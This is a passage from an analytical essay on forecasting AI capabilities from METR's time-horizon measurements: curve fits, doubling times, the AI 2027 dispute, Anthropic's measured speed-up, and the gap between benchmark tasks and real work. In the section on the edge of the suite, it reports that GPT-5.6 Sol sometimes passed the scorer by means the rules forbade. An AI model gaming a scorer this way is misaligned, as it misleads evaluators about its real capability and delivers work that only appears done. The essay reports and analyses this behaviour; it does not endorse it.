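Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's ability, $\alpha_j$, which has no units. They stretched and shifted the abilities to match the logarithms of METR's published horizons as closely as possible, and the two series were almost identical, with an $R^2$ of 0.996. METR's horizons were visibly closer to these rescaled abilities than to the corrected horizons.

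Suppose, for example, that difficulty rises by 1 unit with every doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it rises by only 0.1 per doubling. That range covers 3.9 doublings, so a system needs only 0.39 units of extra ability for its corrected horizon to jump from 2 minutes to 30. With a straight line that gave every doubling 1 unit, the same gain in ability would lengthen the horizon by only 31%. The straight-line value would be wrong in minutes, but it would better reflect how little the system had improved.

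In METR's real data, the flat stretch barely affects the estimate of a system's ability, because the straight-line fit uses results on all 228 tasks and only some of them fall in that stretch. As with ECI and the horizon, some of this correlation arises only because both series rise over time, so the comparison with the corrected horizons is more informative. METR's chart appears to be a sound record of how general skill at software tasks has grown. Someone who needs to know the length of task that a particular GPT-4-era system could complete with 50% success should use the corrected value.

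### Does an AI system fail at a constant rate?

In 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simpler account of why longer tasks are harder. Suppose that an AI system has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, as measured in human time. Its chance of finishing then decays like a radioactive substance:

$$p(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

The failure rate $\lambda$ is the only constant to estimate, while METR's formula has two for each system. The 50% horizon is $\ln 2/\lambda$ and the 80% horizon is $-\ln 0.8/\lambda$, so the 80% horizon is always $0.223/0.693$, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon.

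The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's early time horizon figures for the model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.09 between the 80% and 50% horizons. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes, more than three times the reported figure.

Part of the gap comes from METR's use of a logistic curve, which predicts near-certain success on very short tasks. The fitting method penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the curve gave a failure a 0.1% chance, the penalty is ten times as large as for a failure it gave a 50% chance. AI systems occasionally fail trivial tasks, so the fit reduces those penalties by making the whole curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. METR tested this by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on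 tasks under 15 minutes to passes. The 50% horizon *fell* from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better, and the 80% horizon rose from about 70 minutes to over 2 hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from 0.10 to at least 0.22.

Correcting for errors in the human times also raises the ratio. METR's noise-adjusted figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply ratios of 0.17 to 0.20 with various logistic curves and 0.18 with a Weibull curve, $p(t) = e^{-(\lambda t)^k}$, which becomes Ord's formula when $k = 1$. A ratio of 0.18 corresponds to $k \approx 0.66$. On that curve, the average failure rate per minute over a task is 46% as high when the task is ten times as long. All of these ratios are uncertain, but none reaches 0.32.

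Ord's account could still be right about individual tasks. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of task, and the system's chance of success halves every 30 minutes on one kind and every 20 hours on the other. Each task has a constant failure rate, but across the mixture the 50% horizon is 118 minutes and the 80% horizon is 21 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. The long tasks that the system passes are mostly of the easier kind, which makes the failure rate seem to fall with length. A low ratio is therefore evidence against a single failure rate for the whole suite, but it is compatible with a constant rate within each task.

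If mixing explains the low ratio, a constant rate should fit better on a more uniform set of tasks. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, fitted both curves to 3,840 attempts at 50 problems from Project Euler, a website where people solve mathematical problems by writing programs. They used the geometric mean of the five fastest human solution times as each problem's length, because slower entrants may have started late. This probably makes the human times too short, but shortening them all by the same factor wouldn't affect the shape of either curve.

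Holmes and Schmitt grouped the problems by length and found that a constant failure rate fitted the group averages fairly well, with a median $R^2$ of 0.92 over the 22 AI systems and settings with the best data. They call this moderate support, though averaging hides how much problems of similar length differ. They also used METR-style logistic curves, which gave 50% horizons of about 2.5 to 4.3 hours for the strongest systems. A high $R^2$ on fitted data doesn't show that a constant failure rate fits better than these curves. Choosing between the two formulas would require comparing their errors on held-out problems.

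Their data suggest another reason for a falling failure rate. For most systems, the number of tokens generated per correct answer grew more slowly than the human time. With GPT-5.4, it grew as the human time to the power 0.64, so a problem that took people twice as long needed only 1.6 times as many tokens. If a system failed at a constant rate per token, its failure rate per human minute would then fall with problem length, following a Weibull curve with $k = 0.64$. That is close to the 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks. The match could be a coincidence, since the systems and tasks differ and Holmes and Schmitt counted only problems that a system solved at least half the time.

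### The edge of the suite

A horizon is easiest to estimate when a system passes most tasks shorter than it and fails most longer ones. By February 2026, METR was running out of longer tasks. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, and Lee gives the 95% interval as 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that when the estimate was about 14.5 hours, adding or removing one task could have moved it to something like 8 or 20.

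The formula shows why. The table compares the earlier curve, which has a 12-hour horizon, with an invented curve that has a 24-hour horizon and a steepness of 0.45.

| Human time | Chance of passing, 12-hour horizon | Chance of passing, 24-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 82% | 81% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 69% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 62% |
| 16 hours | 46% | 55% |

If the suite had ten tasks of about 16 hours, the two curves would differ by less than one expected pass on those tasks. Tasks of 50 or 100 hours would help distinguish a slow decline from a steep one, but the suite has none.

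With so few results to constrain the curve, small choices in how to fit it affect the estimated horizon. Until March 2026, METR unintentionally penalized steep curves in its fit, and removing the penalty lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR then tried about a dozen other ways of drawing the curve, including smooth curves with no fixed formula. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from reasonable methods varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizon.

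Leaving out the tasks that are public, about 15% of the total, had a larger effect. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon dropped by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most systems' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. Almost all of the drop came from a few public tasks in which the goal is to improve a piece of AI research code. On one of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had failed every run and Claude Opus 4.6 passed every run. METR suspects that the newer system is good at this kind of work, and that a few such tasks can strongly affect the estimate. Contamination could also explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorised answers.

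In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released later in 2026, passed the scorer by means that the rules didn't allow. Its measured horizon depends on how those runs are counted, which even a perfect curve wouldn't have settled. METR (2026) normally marks such runs as failures, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as passes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

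The three figures measure different things. The lowest estimates what the system achieves when it has to follow the rules, given how it chose to behave. The highest measures how often it satisfies the scorer, which matters little to someone who wants the work done. Leaving out the rule-breaking runs may favour the system, if it tended to break the rules on tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. It also removed all of METR's data for several long tasks that would have been the most informative.

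METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable on this suite. A forecaster can still use such a result as a lower bound if the interval supports it. For GPT-5.6 Sol under the standard scoring, that bound is only about 5 hours.

### Longer tasks

METR released new horizon estimates on 20 November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present with robustness checks and diagnostics in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes tasks that should take people far longer than any in the old one, along with more open-ended tasks, some of which need judgement. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that recent systems such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take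 a person about a working week. A 40-hour week would be longer than the longest task in the old suite.

Longer tasks supply data that the curve lacked, but their human times are harder to establish. METR pays engineers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Four attempts would cost at least $32,000, and many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. Estimating the times would cost much less, but if the estimates are as accurate as those in the old suite, a task estimated at 40 hours could easily take anywhere from 10 to 160. Independent errors of that size partly cancel over many tasks, but a shared tendency to misjudge week-long projects would shift every system's horizon that depends on those tasks.

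The conversion from human time to difficulty may also change. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the nearly straight line found for tasks under 30 hours should continue for longer ones. If the line flattened again between, say, 20 and 100 hours, a small improvement in ability would raise the horizon fivefold. If it steepened, real progress would barely raise the horizon. Testing a straight line against other straight lines wouldn't reveal either change, but the plot of difficulty against human time would.

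Changing the task suite can change a system's measured time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's first suite and 5 hours 20 minutes on the January one. METR attributes such changes mainly to the different tasks and to chance in the runs. As with the corrected FrontierMath problems, comparing GPT-6 Astra with Claude Opus 4.6 requires results for both on the same suite.

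## Extrapolating a capability trend over time

In January 2026, METR published three doubling times for the time horizon of the best AI systems. The horizon had doubled every 197 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The figures come from the same suite of tasks and differ only in how far back the data go, but that choice greatly affects any forecast.

### The fitting window

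The table extends each trend from Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026 and has a measured horizon of 719 minutes, or about 12 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours.

| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon in February 2028 | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 3.6 times | 156 hours | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 570 hours | June 2027 |
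| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 3,500 hours | January 2027 |

By February 2028, the slowest trend gives about four weeks of full-time work and the fastest gives nearly two years.

A long window contains more systems, so one odd result matters less, but using it means assuming that the causes of progress in 2019 still operate in the same way. A short window avoids that assumption but makes the fitted slope noisier. If developers release systems at an even rate, the standard error of the slope is proportional to $W^{-3/2}$, where $W$ is the length of the window, so cutting the window from seven years to two makes the error about 6.5 times as large.

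Kwa and colleagues faced this choice in 2025, when they made the seven-month doubling time their main result and only mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post about METR's update, the faster estimate was one doubling every three to five months, but it was speculative at the time because it came from only six systems.

The same post puts recent growth at about ten times a year, or a doubling every 110 days. But *METR Time Horizons* also predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of developers' compute spending. Suppose a developer's total training compute grows fourfold in a year, and the share used for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 10%. Reinforcement learning then gets 40 times as much compute as the year before. Developers can't keep raising the share this quickly, because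 it can't exceed 100%. If such a shift caused the recent speed-up, a trend fitted to the short window will match growth in 2025 but overestimate it for 2028.

### A backtest of the 2025 trend

A forecaster in February 2025 could have started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 60 minutes and assumed that horizons would double every 207 days. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, which is 1.67 doublings, so the forecast for it would have been about 190 minutes. The table compares this forecast with three others from the same starting point.

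| Assumption | Forecast for February 2026 | Measured horizon divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 minutes | 12 |
| Doubling every 207 days | 190 minutes | 3.8 |
| Doubling every 5 months | 290 minutes | 2.5 |
| Doubling every 3 months | 830 minutes | 0.9 |

Extrapolating the long-run trend gave a much better forecast than assuming no change, but it still missed by nearly a factor of four. The measured value fell between the forecasts based on the speculative rates for 2024. The horizon doubled about every 97 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6.

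The forecast depends on a single noisy starting value. Kwa and colleagues originally estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at around 50 minutes, which would have lowered the forecast to 160 minutes. Predicting 719 minutes with a 207-day doubling time would have required a starting value of about 226 minutes, so an error in the starting value could explain only part of the miss.

The end point is uncertain too. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 870 minutes (akimakimov, 2026, *AGI Progress Journal*) and lowered the estimate after revising its method. The lower end of the 95% interval is 5 hours, still well above the forecast. The choice of system also matters, because OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out on the same day with a horizon of 390 minutes. Without Claude Opus 4.6, the forecast would have been off by closer to a factor of two.

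This wasn't a strict backtest either, because a forecaster in 2025 didn't have the 60-minute figure, which comes from the task suite METR introduced in January 2026. The test also covers only one year, so it counts as roughly one case.

### The arrival of reasoning systems

Ho and colleagues ran a similar test on the capability scores behind the ECI. They fitted a straight line to the best systems' scores up to October 2024 and extended it over the following year. The line slightly underestimated progress.

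Every system that set a new record after the cutoff, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was a reasoning system, trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and colleagues chose the cutoff as a nearly worst case, so the test gives an idea of how far off a forecast can be when the method changes, but not of how often that happens.

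Whether a forecast is only "slightly" off also depends on the units. When Ho and colleagues let the trend change slope once, the best fit had capability rising by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 after. Someone who kept using the earlier slope for a year after the break would end up 0.34 units too low. That doesn't look dramatic on a chart that runs from 1.4 to 2.65 units, but under their formula for converting capability into a time horizon, it is a factor of 3.5, almost as large as the miss in METR's trend.

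### Straight, S-shaped and accelerating curves

On a logarithmic axis, exponential growth is a straight line. Growth that will level off bends downwards from that line, and faster-than-exponential growth bends upwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves using a backtest that moves the cutoff forward one result at a time. The main criterion, fixed in advance, was the average error over the six months after each cutoff.

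Epoch tried this on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. On the first three, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning systems and one for all others. The line for reasoning systems started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, one straight line for all systems did best, but the data cover only about a year before reasoning systems appeared, which makes a change of slope hard to detect.

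The pair of lines has an unfair advantage, because Epoch knew in 2026 that reasoning would matter. A forecaster in early 2024 had no reason to draw a second line, nor any data to fit it to. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't settle on one growth rate. The comparison provides little evidence about a slowdown, since none of the eight curves was S-shaped and six could only stay straight or bend upwards.

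Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue for an S-curve. They fitted one to METR's horizons for 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and found that growth had stopped accelerating on 6 June 2025. METR had reported that S-curves put this inflection point far in the future.

Both results are possible because the two fits minimise different errors. METR's trend fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold overestimate adds the same error at 5 minutes as at 150. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the horizon in minutes, so a twofold overestimate at 5 minutes adds only 25 to the squared error, while a 10% miss at 150 minutes adds 225. The last few systems therefore largely determine the S-curve's shape.

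They also split the horizon into two parts:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

Here $d$ is the release date, $b$ is the ability of the base system and $r$ is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for systems without it. With an S-curve for each part, the inflection point falls in November 2024 for the base system and in June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several such S-curves, spaced out in time, keeps growing rapidly until the last one flattens. A series of separate inventions can therefore look like a single exponential. Whether growth continues depends on whether there will be another invention as important as reasoning, which we can't tell from METR's chart.

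| Curve | Mean squared error, in square minutes |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Two-part formula with S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two-part formula with flexible curves | 512 |
| Two-part formula with exponentials | 2,875 |

Ge and colleagues say that all of these errors are in-sample, meaning they were measured on the same systems used in the fit. They also say the comparison isn't fair, because the fits minimise different quantities and some curves have more constants. For example, the two-part exponential in the last row becomes METR's exponential when $\gamma_2$ is close to zero, so it could have had an error of about 340. Its error was eight times that because Ge and colleagues fitted it to success rates on tasks and then scored it on minutes.

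Later systems, which were not used to fit the single S-curve, can test it. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the curve's inflection point and had a horizon of 214 minutes in METR's January 2026 table. That should be more than half the ceiling, which puts the ceiling below about 430 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 719 minutes, with an interval that extends below 430. But in May METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours (960 minutes) or more, so the single S-curve has failed. The two-part version is harder to reject because its forecast doesn't diverge from METR's trend until around July 2026.

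### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research within about two years. One of the forecasts behind it extended METR's time horizon until it was long enough for a "superhuman coder", and gave considerable weight to a curve on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $T_0$, then $n$ doublings take

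$$T_0\,\frac{1 - 0.9^{\,n}}{0.1}$$

This never exceeds $10\,T_0$, however large $n$ becomes. If the first doubling takes six months (a value chosen for illustration), the horizon becomes infinite after five years.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, argues that neither the data nor the arguments given for this curve justify it. One problem is that the measured horizon the forecast starts from has little effect on its result. In the six-month example, the horizon takes 32 months to grow from 1 hour to 167 hours and 45 months if it starts at 1 minute, so a starting horizon sixty times shorter adds only 13 months. An ordinary exponential would take 44 and 80 months.

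titotal also ran the curve backwards and found that it didn't match METR's history. In the example, the ten doublings before today would have taken over nine years, because each earlier one was slower. At METR's 207 days per doubling, they took less than six. The forecast had a further term for AI systems speeding up research even before the superhuman coder arrived, and titotal argued that it implied implausibly slow progress in the past.

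Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, accepted some of the corrections but defended the accelerating curve. His main argument is conceptual. If AI systems can eventually do every task that people can, however long, the horizon must become infinite at some date, whereas an exponential stays finite at every date. He also expects that going from one-month to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. These are reasons to expect acceleration at some point, but they don't show that it has started or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last.

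The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. By then its revised model also put the full automation of coding several years later than the original model had.

The horizon grew faster in the year after titotal's critique than METR's long-run trend implied. This supports the forecast of acceleration, but not the particular curve titotal criticized, because a single change of slope when reasoning systems arrived explains the same data. The difference matters to a forecaster because the new doubling time should stay about the same after a single change of slope, while on the criticized curve it keeps shrinking.

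### How long a trend will last

Every exponential trend in the physical world ends eventually, but that gives no date. The writer Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, suggests a rule for someone who knows only how old a trend is. If today is a random moment in the trend's life, the fraction of that life already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For a trend of age $a$, the chance that it ends within the next $t$ years is then

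$$P = \frac{t}{a+t}$$

METR's trend is about seven years old, so the chance that it ends within two years is $2/9$, or 22%. It has an even chance of lasting another seven years.

The rule is a useful check on confident predictions that a trend is about to stop, but the 22% depends on when the trend began, which the rule can't determine. That figure counts from 2019, where METR's data start with GPT-2. If the relevant trend is the faster one since 2024, it is only two years old and has a 50% chance of ending within two more. If it began with the growth of deep learning around 2012, the chance is about 13%.

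Today isn't a random moment in the trend's history either, because METR drew its chart when the trend was already old enough to be worth drawing, and nobody charts the trends that fade after a few months. Forecasters also know more about the trend than its age. For example, if a developer spends $10 billion on training this year and triples its spending every year, it would have to spend $2.4 trillion a year five years from now. Someone who thinks the trend needs such growth should put its chance of ending within five years above the rule's 42%.

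It's also unclear what counts as an end. A trend with a seven-month doubling time ends if that time shortens to three months or lengthens to two years, but someone who hears "22% chance of ending" will probably think of the slowdown. METR's trend alone isn't enough to test a probability, so testing the rule would require a large set of past technology trends, each examined at a random date, to see whether 22% of those seven years old ended within two years.

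### Detecting a structural break

Deciding that a trend has already changed is easier than predicting when it will, though it's still easy to get wrong. The usual method is to fit a line that can bend once:

$$y(t) = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\,t-\tau)$$

The slope is $b$ before the date $\tau$ and $b+c$ after it, so progress has sped up by a factor of $(b+c)/b$. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne, describes how Anthropic applies this kind of two-piece fit to its own version of the ECI.

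If the analyst also searches for the date that gives the best fit, random scatter will often produce a bend. Ho and colleagues measured this on artificial data. Their method detected a true doubling of the rate within two to three months when noise was moderate and every system sped up. But in data with no acceleration, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period.

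Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has recently doubled in speed, and the method catches 90% of true cases. After an alarm, the chance that the acceleration is real is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.38} \approx 37\%$$

An alarm is therefore a reason to look for other evidence. On the real data, the method found the April 2024 break. The speed-up was 1.95-fold, just under the twofold threshold that Ho and colleagues had set for an alarm.

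A single jump can also look like a change of slope. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year, with a system released every three months. Six months after the supposed break, one unusually large training run adds 5 points, and every later system keeps that gain. Measured from the break, the scores over the first year are 0, 2.5, 10, 12.5 and 15. The best bent line through them rises by 16 points a year, an apparent speed-up of 1.6 times, although the underlying rate never changed. A formula with an extra term for a jump recovers the true slope. For the end of the second year, the bent line predicts 32 points and the formula with the jump predicts 25, so scores from new systems will eventually show which is right.

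People made this kind of mistake, or at least risked it, with Mythos Preview. The post *Over eight months of progress in two* converted the system's jump on Anthropic's index into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon within two months and calculated a horizon of 87 hours. METR's suite could show only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, so this forecast remains untested. The next system, Claude Opus 4.7, did not support such a pace. Anthropic had fitted a line rising 13.6 points a year to eight earlier systems, and Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above it, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. However, Opus 4.7 was not meant to be Anthropic's most capable system.

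### Anthropic after October 2025

METR had better data for its study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Infobae (2026) reports that METR's staff worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They had scores for unreleased systems, figures on training compute and interviews with researchers. METR found that Anthropic's scores on its own index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before then, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

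METR's overall judgement is more cautious than that interval. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its systems at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

The unreleased systems help distinguish a one-time jump from a change in the trend's slope. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. thezvi accepts that the public systems alone could fit a single step at Mythos with no change of pace afterwards, but argues that the unreleased ones rule this out. Including the unreleased systems raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 times, the figure Anthropic had published with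 Haiku 5.5, to 1.9 times.

Toby Ord still thinks a jump explains part of the speed-up. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. Allowing for that gain reduces the speed-up to a factor of about 1.4. Ord's figure is just outside METR's interval, which is possible because an interval for a slope usually assumes a particular curve shape. However, METR repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks and with some systems left out, and almost every version gave a factor of about two.

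The ratio also depends on the earlier rate. METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If an index rose by 12 points a year when 15 would have been normal, and now rises by 24, the measured speed-up is 2 times, but the speed-up over normal progress is only 1.6 times.

These differences affect a real decision, because Anthropic had committed to stronger security and monitoring once AI made its research fast enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez recounts that the company's August report put the speed-up below a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the private data. The index had an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so it couldn't show on its own whether the speed-up was above or below 2. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold. *AI 2027* had placed a speed-up of this size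 in early 2027, so on this measure events are now a few months ahead of the scenario.

#### The redacted evidence

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, the missing material includes estimates of the speed-up in training, forecasts for future systems, analysis of several bottlenecks, and a breakdown of progress between compute, data and algorithms. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

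The redactions weaken the explanation of the speed-up most. METR estimates that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but calls this number very uncertain. The published evidence is mostly interviews, surveys and timing. In informal polls, staff said the newest internal system made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treats as very weak evidence. The timing supports the explanation better, because the trend bent in October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. METR says the redacted evidence made it more confident in the twofold figure. That deserves some weight because METR was free to publish its conclusions, but other researchers can't test the redacted evidence.

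#### Rising inputs

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute the faster progress to rising inputs. If they are right, the inputs' percentage growth rate must have risen. Ho and colleagues model capability as rising with the logarithm of training compute, so if compute grows fourfold every year, capability rises in a straight line. To double the slope through compute alone, a developer would need sixteenfold growth every year.

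METR is confident that training compute did not accelerate in this way. If so, the other inputs must account for more of the acceleration. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, about 0.3 from better methods and the rest from more compute. If Anthropic's progress divided up similarly and the contribution from compute stayed the same, the contribution from methods would have had to become about 2.7 times as large for total progress to be 1.9 times as fast. This division is very uncertain. Their range for methods, 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, puts the required increase anywhere from 2 to 6 times.

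Anthropic could have bought some of that extra progress with more researchers, more data or more compute for experiments. Rodriguez reports METR's view that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. The work of AI systems is also an input, so the economists' explanation and METR's partly overlap, but they lead to different forecasts. If the extra progress comes from spending, it should slow when spending does, whereas if it comes from better AI systems, each generation can speed up the next.

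#### The frontier as a whole

Anthropic's speed-up is much harder to see among the best public systems from all developers. In Epoch's data up to September 2026, the frontier of the ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no new change in slope in October 2025. If the whole frontier had started rising 1.9 times as fast that October, it would have been about 12 points above the earlier trend by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month, 17 points more than GPT-5 had 13 months earlier, so the frontier was only about 2 points above the trend.

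The two findings can both be true. Epoch's frontier includes only systems that outsiders can test, while METR also counted Anthropic's unreleased ones. The two indices also use different benchmarks. METR considers it possible, too, that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals or had previously tuned its systems less closely to the benchmarks. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

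The explanations lead to different predictions for 2027. If Anthropic was catching up, its rate should fall back towards that of the frontier once it has caught up. If AI assistance is the main cause, other developers with equally capable systems should speed up too, and the ECI frontier should bend upwards.

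## Carrying a benchmark result over to real work

METR based its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up on an index of tasks that are easy to check. It warned that the index may therefore exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The same doubt applies to any forecast of performance at work based on test scores, because jobs differ from tests in ways that the formulas leave out.

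### How test tasks differ from jobs

Evaluators need tasks they can run thousands of times and score with little effort. Lee points out that tasks at work are often connected to other tasks, goals change along the way, and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did the task well. The table lists five common differences and how each would usually bias a forecast for real work.

| Feature of the test | What happens at work | Bias in the forecast |
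|---|---|---|
| Automatic scoring | People also care whether the result is readable, maintainable and worth having | Too high if the scorer ignores quality, too low if it rejects good work |
| Clear instructions | The request may be vague, or may address the wrong problem | Too high, unless the system can ask questions |
| Little context | An employee already knows the project and finishes sooner than an outsider would | Too high, if the test recorded outsiders' times |
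| No colleagues | The work depends on what other people want and do | Too high |
| Cheap mistakes | An error can destroy data or lose a customer | The success rate may be right, but the value of the work is too high |

Most of these biases make AI systems look better than they would be at work. Testing a system alone usually has the opposite effect, because at work an employee can notice that it has gone wrong and correct it.

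METR (2025) studied the effect of automatic scoring on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. METR scored the AI agents' code with the original programmers' tests, then reviewed it by hand. Code that passed the tests often wasn't ready to use because of problems such as poor formatting or documentation. The sample was small, and 15 of the tasks came from one project. METR also chose only tasks that already had tests, which made them easier to check than much of a programmer's work.

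### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can measure success at work directly, because their own researchers give agents thousands of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported success rates from January to July, grouped by the estimated time a person would need for each task. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, this method gives a success rate of 50%, although the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

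OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't give a success rate, so it's hard to test. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

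OpenAI published an update under the same main title in November. *Research acceleration* reports that the estimated success rate of agents working on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam notes that the method had changed since September, so the two series shouldn't be combined into one trend.

Success depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines three rates from OpenAI's update with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report about the update.

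| Kind of task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished systems for users | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

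With differences this large, the average success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. If researchers divide their requests equally between monitoring and code for running finished systems, the average is 52%. If they learn from experience and make 70% of their requests about monitoring, it rises to 63%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges such changes may explain part of the increase since March. The average could also understate the agents' improvement if researchers gave better agents harder work of the same length.

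#### Naam's comparison

Naam estimated the length of task on which agents succeed 80% of the time, using OpenAI's data and a similar chart that Google released with Gemini 4 Argon. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Converting capability scores into METR's 80% horizon gave about 9 hours and 6 hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long. He also found that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

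OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check, which counts every task of two to four hours as 2.8 hours and every task of four to eight hours as 5.7 hours. Fitting METR's S-curve to October's rates of 46% and 35% then gives a steepness of 0.66, close to the 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's suite. The 50% horizon is 2 hours 13 minutes and the 80% horizon is 16 minutes. The 80% horizon matches Naam's figure exactly, but this is partly luck, because it is extrapolated to about a tenth of the shorter task length in the fit.

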